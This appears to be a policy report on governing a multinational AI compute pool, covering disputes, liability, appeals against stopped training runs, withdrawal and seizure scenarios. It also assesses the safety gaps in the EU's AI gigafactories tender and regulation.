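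ITER's dispute procedure is open to the organisation as well as its members. The chair mediates unless he or she comes from a country involved in the dispute, in which case a representative of another member does. The mediator must recommend a solution within 90 days, but a member can reject it and then refuse arbitration. This may suit governments that have to work together for decades, because it keeps them talking, but it would be a poor way to decide who may hold a model's weights.

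The EU courts can give a binding ruling against either side. A company can also challenge a decision that an EU body has addressed to it, but it generally has to file within two months. A case at the General Court often takes more than a year, and one at the International Court of Justice usually takes several, so a disputed model would probably be obsolete before the ruling.

Neither the CERN Convention nor the ITER Agreement contains a general rule about what happens to disputed work while a dispute is pending. Under EU law, a challenge to a decision does not suspend it unless the court says so. The pool should write its own rule, because otherwise a member could easily delay a safety order or a purchase of chips by starting a lawsuit. During a dispute, the weights would stay where they are and the members would keep paying. A member that contested a bill could pay the disputed part into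 a separate account.

### Outsiders harmed by the facility

Suppose a thief steals a model from the facility and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers in a country that doesn't share the facility. If the facility has legal immunity like ITER's, a court may refuse to hear the hospital's claim against it.

ITER must compensate people for damage it is legally liable for, but under its treaty this promise does not waive its immunity. The council must approve the details of any compensation. If the amount exceeds ITER's budget and insurance, the members must discuss a budget increase, which requires unanimous agreement. No member is liable simply because it belongs to the organisation. The hospital might therefore be unable to enforce the promise, and one member could block a large payment.

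The council can waive ITER's immunity in a particular case, but the injured person has to rely on the council's goodwill. EuroHPC's template offers more practical protection. It requires the operator to carry insurance, and if an outsider sues EuroHPC over damage the operator caused, the operator must help with the case and is liable for the whole amount.

The pool could waive immunity in advance for claims up to a fixed limit and let independent arbitrators decide them. A levy of 1 per cent on the value of its machine time would raise about $6 million a year, or $30 million in five years. That might compensate one hospital, but not the victims of a large attack on a power grid. For larger claims, the members could agree to share the cost in proportion to their contributions, up to a second limit, because a small country might not join if its liability were unlimited.

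Victims would still have to prove that the stolen model came from the facility and made the attack possible. If equally capable open models were available, the attacker might have succeeded without it. Arbitrators should therefore be able to see the operator's access records and the evaluators' reports, which victims have no other way to get.

### An appeal within ten working days

A user whose run has been stopped needs a faster way to appeal than going to court. The pool could appoint a panel of about 15 engineers, lawyers and scientists who do not work for the operator, the safety authority or any user. Three of them would hear each appeal, and none of the three could come from the user's country or have ties to a competitor. A member whose ministry or laboratory owned the run could appeal on the same terms.

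The operator would save the weights and preserve the logs as soon as it stopped the run. The user would receive written reasons within one working day and have three more to appeal. The hearing would take place by the seventh day, with the user's own expert present, and the decision would follow by the tenth. If the safety authority had secret intelligence, the three judges would see it, and the user would get a summary.

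The judges would decide whether the safety authority had its facts right, followed the council's rules and could have achieved the same protection with a milder measure. They could lift the stop, confirm it, or let the run continue under conditions, such as removing a dataset. They could not change the danger threshold, which the council sets.

The stop would remain in force until the judges decided, because nobody can recall a dangerous model that escapes during the appeal. Over ten working days, or two calendar weeks, a run on 10,000 chips would lose about 2.9 million accelerator-hours, worth $5.7 million, but the user can resume it from the saved weights. If the judges missed their deadline, the stop would continue, and the user would receive extra hours for each day of delay.

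A user that won its case should get its lost hours back, with priority in the next schedule. Financial compensation would be harder to get. Under EuroHPC's template, the partners exclude the operator's liability for indirect losses such as lost profits, and the pool would probably want a similar term. That would be hard on a start-up that missed a deadline with its investors because its run was stopped. A small fund for proven direct costs would help, and would also give the safety authority a reason to stop runs only on good evidence.

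### Leaving the pool

A CERN member can leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice, so it has to wait between one and two years. The council can also set a minimum period for taking part in a particular programme.

ITER's notice period works the same way, but leaving is more expensive. A departing member still owes its contribution to the construction cost and, if it leaves while the reactor is operating, its share of the dismantling cost. It keeps its existing rights and obligations, including licences to use the project's inventions.

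An AI pool could require members to stay for the first five years, about the life of its first chips, and then to give a year's notice. Otherwise, a member that pays 30 per cent could threaten to leave unless a safety rule was relaxed. However, a long commitment could trap a member that thinks the facility has become dangerous. If the council weakened a safety rule, any member that had voted against the change could have 60 days to leave on shorter notice.

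| | During the notice period | After the member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time | Its usual share, but no run that would finish after the exit date | None |
| Chips | They stay in the pool | It receives money for its share of their remaining value |
| Model weights | The usual gates apply | It keeps models that have passed the gate for release; models on hold stay at the facility |
| Safety duties | All of them | It must still protect secret models and methods, and report incidents involving them |

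The departing member should receive money rather than chips. If C took its 8,000 H100-equivalents home, it could complete more than eight runs of 10²⁵ FLOP a year without shared checks. If chips lost their value evenly over five years, C would receive 60 per cent of its share of the purchase price for a two-year-old chip. The pool could pay in instalments and stop if C broke its remaining safety duties.

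Copying ITER's permanent licences could be dangerous if a court read them as giving a right to a model's weights. C may have paid a fifth of the cost of a jointly trained model and deserves some continuing benefit. It could keep the right to use the model through the facility's service, with the same safeguards as everyone else. The remaining members would have to encrypt the weights of models on hold again with a new key, because C's part of the old key might still help a thief.

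The host needs a stricter withdrawal rule because the other members cannot operate without its site. ITER's host cannot withdraw at all, but the pool's host could leave after giving three years' notice, once a replacement site was ready.

### If the host seizes the machines

If C, which hosts the machines, sent police into the building and ordered the staff to train a model for its army, the ordinary penalties would achieve little. C could do without its vote, and the other countries could not withhold machine time they no longer controlled. A clause like EuroHPC's, which requires the operator to help move the machine, would be useless if the police blocked its removal.

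Legal procedures would also be too slow. ITER's mediation can take 90 days, while C could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the whole pool in about 85 days. The International Court of Justice can order temporary measures much sooner, but it has no police force to enforce them.

The members therefore have to limit in advance what anyone could gain by seizing the facility. The divided encryption key would protect the stored weights, but not models already running. An officer in another country could block any further release of keys as soon as the alarm sounded.

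Dividing the chips equally between two countries would double the time C needed for the same run to about 170 days and let the other members keep half of their capacity, but large training runs are harder to spread over distant sites. The members could also ask the host to place a deposit in a foreign bank, though few governments would put up the full price of 40,000 chips. Neither measure would get the chips back from a determined host, but C would gain much less from taking them.

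### If a member uses its quota for a banned run

Suppose B gives 6.9 million of its hours to a government laboratory that claims to be training a language model for translation. The laboratory secretly adds records of successful cyberattacks to the training data. Monitoring confirms that the job is a training run, as approved. The first checkpoint test, a third of the way through the run, exposes the deception when the model scores far higher than forecast on hacking tasks.

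The operator stops the run and preserves the evidence. The laboratory appeals, loses the appeal ten working days later, and forfeits the model. The safety authority then has to find out whether B's government knew about the breach. If the laboratory also deceived its own government, a ban on the people responsible is enough, though B's contact office should lose the right to approve large users until it improves its checks.

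If a ministry ordered the run, B itself should be penalised. The council could withhold three times the hours that B had granted, which comes to 20.7 million hours, about 35 per cent of B's yearly share. The penalty has to exceed the size of the run because some breaches will go undetected. Three of the other five members would have to approve it, and B would have no vote.

B might respond by refusing to pay its contribution. It would then automatically lose the rest of its machine time, while the others would lose a quarter of their budget. They could delay buying replacement chips for a year, so they would not have to give in immediately.

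The penalties are much weaker if the laboratory has already smuggled out a copy of the weights. The council can demand its deletion, but B could keep another copy. Expelling B would end the inspectors' right to visit the laboratory. The other members would probably do better to keep B in the pool, warn their own network defenders, and withhold B's machine time until the inspectors have investigated where the copies went.

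## Judging a real case: the European Union's AI gigafactories

The European Union's planned AI gigafactories are the nearest real equivalent to the example pool. A gigafactory is a very large data centre for developing and running AI models. The EU and participating countries intend to buy part of the computing time at up to seven gigafactories, but private consortia will build and run them. Governments will therefore be large customers rather than owners, which limits the safety rules they can impose.

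### The plan as it stands

In January 2026 the Council of the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/150, which gives EuroHPC the legal power to support gigafactories. All national delegations voted in favour, according to the Council's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). EuroHPC opened the tender on 30 July. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divides the tender into two lots and measures capacity in H100-equivalents.

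| | Lot 1: medium | Lot 2: large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, per project | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

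A large gigafactory would open with at least as much capacity as the whole six-country pool. It would need far fewer chips than its capacity in H100 equivalents, because EuroHPC's index takes account of a chip's memory bandwidth and its speed in several number formats. One NVIDIA Vera Rubin chip counts as 7.26 H100s, so about 14,000 would be enough for an expanded large site.

The EU has firm funding only for the first phase, with €1 billion available until the end of 2027. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. EuroHPC JU estimates that each gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, with companies and investors paying most of it. Scientific Computing World's *EuroHPC launches AI Gigafactories call to expand Europe's sovereign AI computing capacity* puts the plan's private investment at more than €20 billion.

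EuroHPC first set a deadline of 12 November for all bids, then moved it to 3 December, and on 5 November extended it to February for the medium sites. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. Winners have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to start operating. If they sign in spring 2027, some sites may not open until autumn 2028, which leaves time to write better rules for their users.

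### Who gets the time and who votes

The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match its contribution. The consortium pays for everything else, including the building and the running costs. The regulation lets the EU either own part of the machine or buy time on it in advance, and under the tender it buys time. Each public partner gets time in proportion to what it pays.

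When governments buy computing time, their share of the machine depends on the price, so two contributions of 17 per cent may not give the public a third of it. Suppose the EU and the states each pay the full €200 million for a large site's first phase, which requires equipment worth at least €1.18 billion. At an assumed €2 per H100-equivalent hour, their €400 million would buy 200 million hours over five years. A site with 40,000 H100-equivalents provides about 1.5 billion hours in that time, so the public would get only 13 per cent. The price would have to fall to about 80 cents per hour for the public to get a third.

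New chips do more work for the same money, so the real price may well be below €2. The consortium and its commercial customers would still control at least two-thirds of the machine in this example, and perhaps almost nine-tenths. States can buy more time if they follow the EU's rules on state aid. A safety rule that covered only public hours would miss most of the work at the site.

EuroHPC's governing board decides the conditions for using the EU's hours. The European Commission must agree, along with at least 55 per cent of the participating EU countries, representing at least 65 per cent of those countries' population. If all 27 take part, that means at least 15 countries. Germany, France and Italy could together block a rule, because they have well over 35 per cent of the EU's population.

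The 75 per cent majority, with votes weighted by payment, applies only to the board's decisions about a gigafactory's public governance body, which is made up of representatives of the Commission and the states that fund the site. In one of EuroHPC's examples, two states pay €120 million and €80 million towards a large site. The Commission would have 50 per cent of the board's votes on decisions about that body, and the states would have 30 and 20 per cent. The Commission could therefore pass a decision with the state that pays more, but not with the one that pays less.

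The public governance body must approve three things in advance:

- access agreements with foreign entities that might threaten the EU's strategic interests or security;
- major changes to the gigafactory's ownership, finances or legal structure, including moving critical assets out of the EU;
- significant changes to its strategic purpose.

The regulation gives the body no power over individual training runs and requires it to respect the consortium's "management and operational autonomy". If the body did make such decisions, its membership would also be a problem. When only the host country matches the EU's money, that country and the Commission are the only members, so other countries that could suffer from a dangerous model have no seat.

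The regulation requires each hosting agreement to give the EU's Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes. The court is better suited to disputes about unpaid bills or poor service than to an urgent dispute about a training run.

### Protection against foreign control

The EU's rules for gigafactories contain far more about foreign interference than about dangerous models. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) lists the main changes that member states made to the Commission's proposal, including stronger safeguards against foreign participants that might threaten the EU's interests. Neither the listed changes nor the adopted regulation requires models to be tested.

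To address this concern, the tender requires every consortium to have a coordinator that is based in the EU and under EU control. To judge who controls the coordinator, officials consider share ownership, special voting rights, management appointments, commercial dependence and loans. Qualified staff of the coordinator or the site's host entity must run the critical services from inside the EU. The consortium must also keep operational data, including logs, in the EU, and may not subcontract core technical work to entities established outside it.

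Some of these measures would also make models safer. Encryption, strong physical security and separate areas for sensitive work make it harder to steal weights, and EU control makes it harder for a foreign government to seize the site's records. But these measures do not stop an authorised European user from training a dangerous model and taking it away.

The protection against foreign law is also incomplete. EuroHPC JU wants each gigafactory to be immune from unauthorised access under the laws of non-EU countries, but all 11 entries in its index of eligible chips and systems come from NVIDIA, AMD or Google. Bidders can propose other chips and systems, but will probably depend on American suppliers for years. In the tender, EuroHPC JU deals with this partly by scoring bidders on compliance with export controls. It also asks for European-controlled software within four years of opening, but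 only encourages the use of European chips.

The tender exempts a site's biggest commercial customers from some of the conditions on European control and data storage. These "anchor customers", which can include large American cloud companies, may run their own services on a block of the gigafactory's chips. The gigafactory must still screen the final users of those services, as well as its own users, whatever the commercial arrangement.

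That is one of the best safety provisions in the tender. It closes the loophole in which a user who fails the operator's checks rents the same chips from a cloud company. The public governance body will monitor who uses the site and how well the screening works, but it can only suggest improvements.

The main weakness is that the screening is aimed at foreign applicants rather than dangerous projects. The tender calls for a "robust screening mechanism" and specifies what happens to foreign applicants who raise strategic concerns, but it sets no common standard for checking a user's purpose, funding or training data. A European start-up with European owners could therefore pass even if its project was dangerous.

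Bidders also have little to gain from excellent screening. EuroHPC assesses it as part of a criterion for service quality, security and trustworthiness, which is worth at most 3 of the 100 points in the final ranking. The number of chips is worth up to 12.5 points, and the price up to 25. A bidder for a large site could gain 5 points by opening with 70,000 H100-equivalents instead of 40,000. EuroHPC rejects any bid that scores below 9 out of 15 on the criterion that includes screening, but a bidder could still reach 9 with good user support and cybersecurity but mediocre screening.

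### What the AI Act covers and what it misses

The tender requires gigafactories to comply with the EU's AI Act, but most of the act's duties for general-purpose models fall on developers. This division of duties works best for the largest training runs. A company could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month on a large gigafactory after its expansion, and would have to test the model itself. If the gigafactory repeated all of this testing, it would add cost with little benefit.

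Even then, the people who can act on the information may not have it. If the company's own test halfway through the run showed that the model had become very good at hacking, the company and perhaps the Commission would know, but the operator, which could stop the run in minutes, might not. Similarly, if the operator saw signs of a second, undeclared run, the Commission might not find out. Regulation 2026/150 does not require developers to share their test results with the operator, or the operator to tell the Commission what it sees.

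Small projects can escape both sets of rules. Suppose a four-person biotechnology start-up in an EU country rents 350 accelerator-hours from a cloud company that has a block of chips at a gigafactory, and uses them to further train an open-weight model on data about dangerous pathogens. Screening finds nothing wrong with the company. The extra training would normally be too small to give the start-up a developer's duties under the AI Act. The public governance body has no reason to get involved because no foreign entity is present, so nobody has to examine the data or test the resulting model.

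The tender does mention AI safety tools, but they would probably not help in this case. EuroHPC divides the services it wants into three layers:

| Layer | What the user gets | Safety tools in the tender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct access to chips, storage and networks, for expert users | None specific to AI models |
| 2 | Ready-made software for training and adapting models | None specific to AI models |
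| 3 | Finished models and AI services, mainly for public bodies and small companies | Guardrails, safety compliance tools and audits |

Guardrails are filters and other controls on what people can do with a model. The operator can add them in Layer 3, where it runs the model, but a start-up running its own software on Layer 1 can leave them out. Layer 3 will initially make up half of the computing time that governments buy at medium sites and 40 per cent at large ones, so many public users will benefit from its safeguards. The rest of the public time covers the layers where people train models.

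Incident reporting also falls under several laws. The tender requires gigafactories to follow NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, which requires operators to warn authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours. That should cover a break-in or the theft of model weights. The AI Act covers serious incidents involving the most capable models. Neither law clearly covers a near miss, such as when a user secretly trains a small model for cyberattacks but the operator catches it before it causes harm.

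### Free time for open frontier models

Article 12b(11) of the regulation lets the EU give free computing time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models". The November 2025 draft had the same provision in paragraph 6d. EuroHPC would choose the projects through an EU-wide competition, and member states could add their own computing time. The finished models "shall be made widely available" to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe.

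These models could be powerful. At €2 an hour, the EU's half of the first-phase money for one large site would buy 20 million hours a year. That is enough for a training run of almost 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly three times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The act would therefore require the developer to test the model. But EuroHPC would have no explicit power to keep the weights at the gigafactory if the tests showed that the model was dangerous, and the duty to make the model widely available has no exception for dangerous models.

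Much depends on the word "open", which the regulation does not define. It could mean that anyone can download the weights, but the duty to make a model available covers only specified groups of European users. EuroHPC could argue that a service for verified universities, companies and public bodies is enough, at least until evaluators have cleared the weights for publication.

This narrower reading would disappoint researchers who expect to download the weights. EuroHPC should define the word in the competition rules, before it gives anyone free computing time. A developer that had planned its business around an open release would reasonably object if officials reinterpreted the word after the model was trained.

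### The gigafactories task by task

The table compares the regulation and the tender's requirements with the tasks of a well-governed shared facility. Individual contracts may contain additional safeguards. "Article" refers to the EuroHPC regulation as amended in January 2026. The last column shows what governments could do without a new law.

| Task | Score | What the rules provide | How to fill the gap |
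|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the purpose | Partial | Broad aims in Article 4(1)(i); approval for a change of purpose in Article 12b(18)(c); no specific list of dangerous uses | List forbidden uses in access conditions and contracts |
| Legal form, host and votes | Present | Article 12b(1) and (17); Article 6(5a) and (5b) of the statutes | – |
| Dividing machine time | Present | Time in proportion to payment, Article 12b(13); conditions for the EU's hours, Article 12b(14)–(16) | Reserve hours for evaluators |
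| Checking users | Partial | Screening of all final users, tender section 3(b); approval for sensitive foreign access, Article 12b(18)(a) | Add common checks on purpose, funding and ownership |
| Sorting requests by risk | Absent | No risk tiers, though Article 12b(14)(c) allows special rules for security-related projects | Adopt tiers for the EU's hours, then for national hours |
| Checking what runs | Partial | Accounts of machine time and a yearly audit report, with data on use of the EU's hours, Article 12b(17)(f) and (l) | Require logs and workload checks by contract |
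| Testing models | Absent | No capability evaluation by the facility; the AI Act makes some developers test | Make tests a condition of access |
| Stopping a run or holding back weights | Absent | No such power in Article 12b(18) | Name a safety authority in contracts and users' terms |
| Protecting the site and its data | Present | Cybersecurity and physical security, tender sections 3(b) and 3(g) | Set a security level for dangerous weights |
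| Reporting incidents | Partial | NIS2 alignment, tender section 3(b); AI Act duties for some developers | Add near misses and a shared reporting channel |
| Breaches and disputes | Partial | Liability and the Court of Justice, Article 12b(17)(k) and (m); no scale of penalties for dangerous use | Put suspensions and fast appeals in users' terms |
| Ending the arrangement | Partial | Transfer of ownership and phasing out, Article 12b(12) and (17)(i)–(j) | Agree who keeps models on hold and their records |

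These scores partly reflect the plan's purpose. The EU designed it to get large machines built quickly, with private money and under European control, not to create a safety institution. Its rules on payments, votes and foreign ownership are detailed. The three gaps still matter because they all concern dangerous work by legitimate users.

### What access conditions and contracts could add

EuroHPC's governing board could start with the EU's own computing hours. Under Article 12b(14), the board sets the conditions for their use, so it could require risk tiers and capability evaluations without a new EU regulation. For example, it could require that a model trained with sensitive biological data stay at the gigafactory until evaluators have tested it. Users would accept this condition in their agreements, which would give EuroHPC a contractual right to hold the weights.

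The evaluators could also get machine time under the existing rules. Public bodies can use the EU's hours free of charge, and the regulation requires the board to reserve computing resources for EU-funded research projects and give them priority in the schedule. A national AI safety institute could qualify by either route. With 20 million hours a year at one site, EuroHPC could support two training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP and the full programme of tests for both. Each run and its tests would take about 7.8 million hours, so more than 4 million hours would be left for smaller projects.

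The computing time that member states buy needs a separate agreement. EuroHPC JU told the states before the tender that they could manage and allocate this time. Without common conditions, they could give it to a laboratory that EuroHPC had refused. Each participating state must sign an administrative agreement with EuroHPC that covers its access time, reporting and audits. The states could include the common safety conditions in these agreements and still choose their own projects.

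Most of the hours are private, and these are the hardest for safety rules to cover. But Article 12b(17)(b) requires contracts to give the EU effective and proportionate "scrutiny and control" of the gigafactory to protect its security. EuroHPC could use this to ask for inspections, prompt incident reports and a power to pause dangerous work. Lawmakers probably had foreign interference in mind when they wrote the clause, so a consortium might challenge such a broad reading. Writing these requirements clearly into the contract would be safer than arguing after an incident about what "security" means.

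Timing limits what EuroHPC can put in these contracts. Bidders accept the model contract when they submit their bids, and EU procurement law generally bars substantial changes to a contract after the competition. But bidders for the medium sites have until February to bid, so they can still promise better screening, monitoring or an isolated test area. EuroHPC could hold a winner to those promises.

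Governments will have another chance in the expansion phase, when they sign new specific contracts. These contracts set out the services governments want and may be worth four times as much EU money as the first phase. EuroHPC could order an isolated area for evaluators as one of those services. It can also refuse to proceed if a consortium has not met its existing obligations, but that threat will work only if the first contracts state the safety obligations clearly.

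All the sites should have the same minimum terms, or operators might compete for customers by asking fewer questions. EuroHPC set a precedent when it approved template hosting agreements for its AI supercomputers and required the governing board's consent for any deviation (EuroHPC JU, 2024). The tender already tests who controls a coordinator, and the gigafactories could apply the same test to every large user.

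Investors may object that stricter rules will send customers to commercial clouds, which rarely ask to test a customer's model. This concern is serious because the consortia must pay at least two-thirds of the equipment cost and all the running costs. The objection is much weaker against conditions on public hours, because governments have already paid for those hours and can choose who uses them. For private hours, EuroHPC could begin with measures that place little burden on honest customers, such as a standard declaration of purpose, retention of activity logs and a duty to report suspected misuse.

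Requiring tests of every dangerous model on private hours would be harder. The consortium would have to accept the tests in its contract and require them of its customers, including cloud companies that may refuse to let outsiders examine their users' models. If the consortium did not agree, the EU would probably need a new law. That law should also cover other large data centres, or a developer could avoid the tests by renting the same chips elsewhere.
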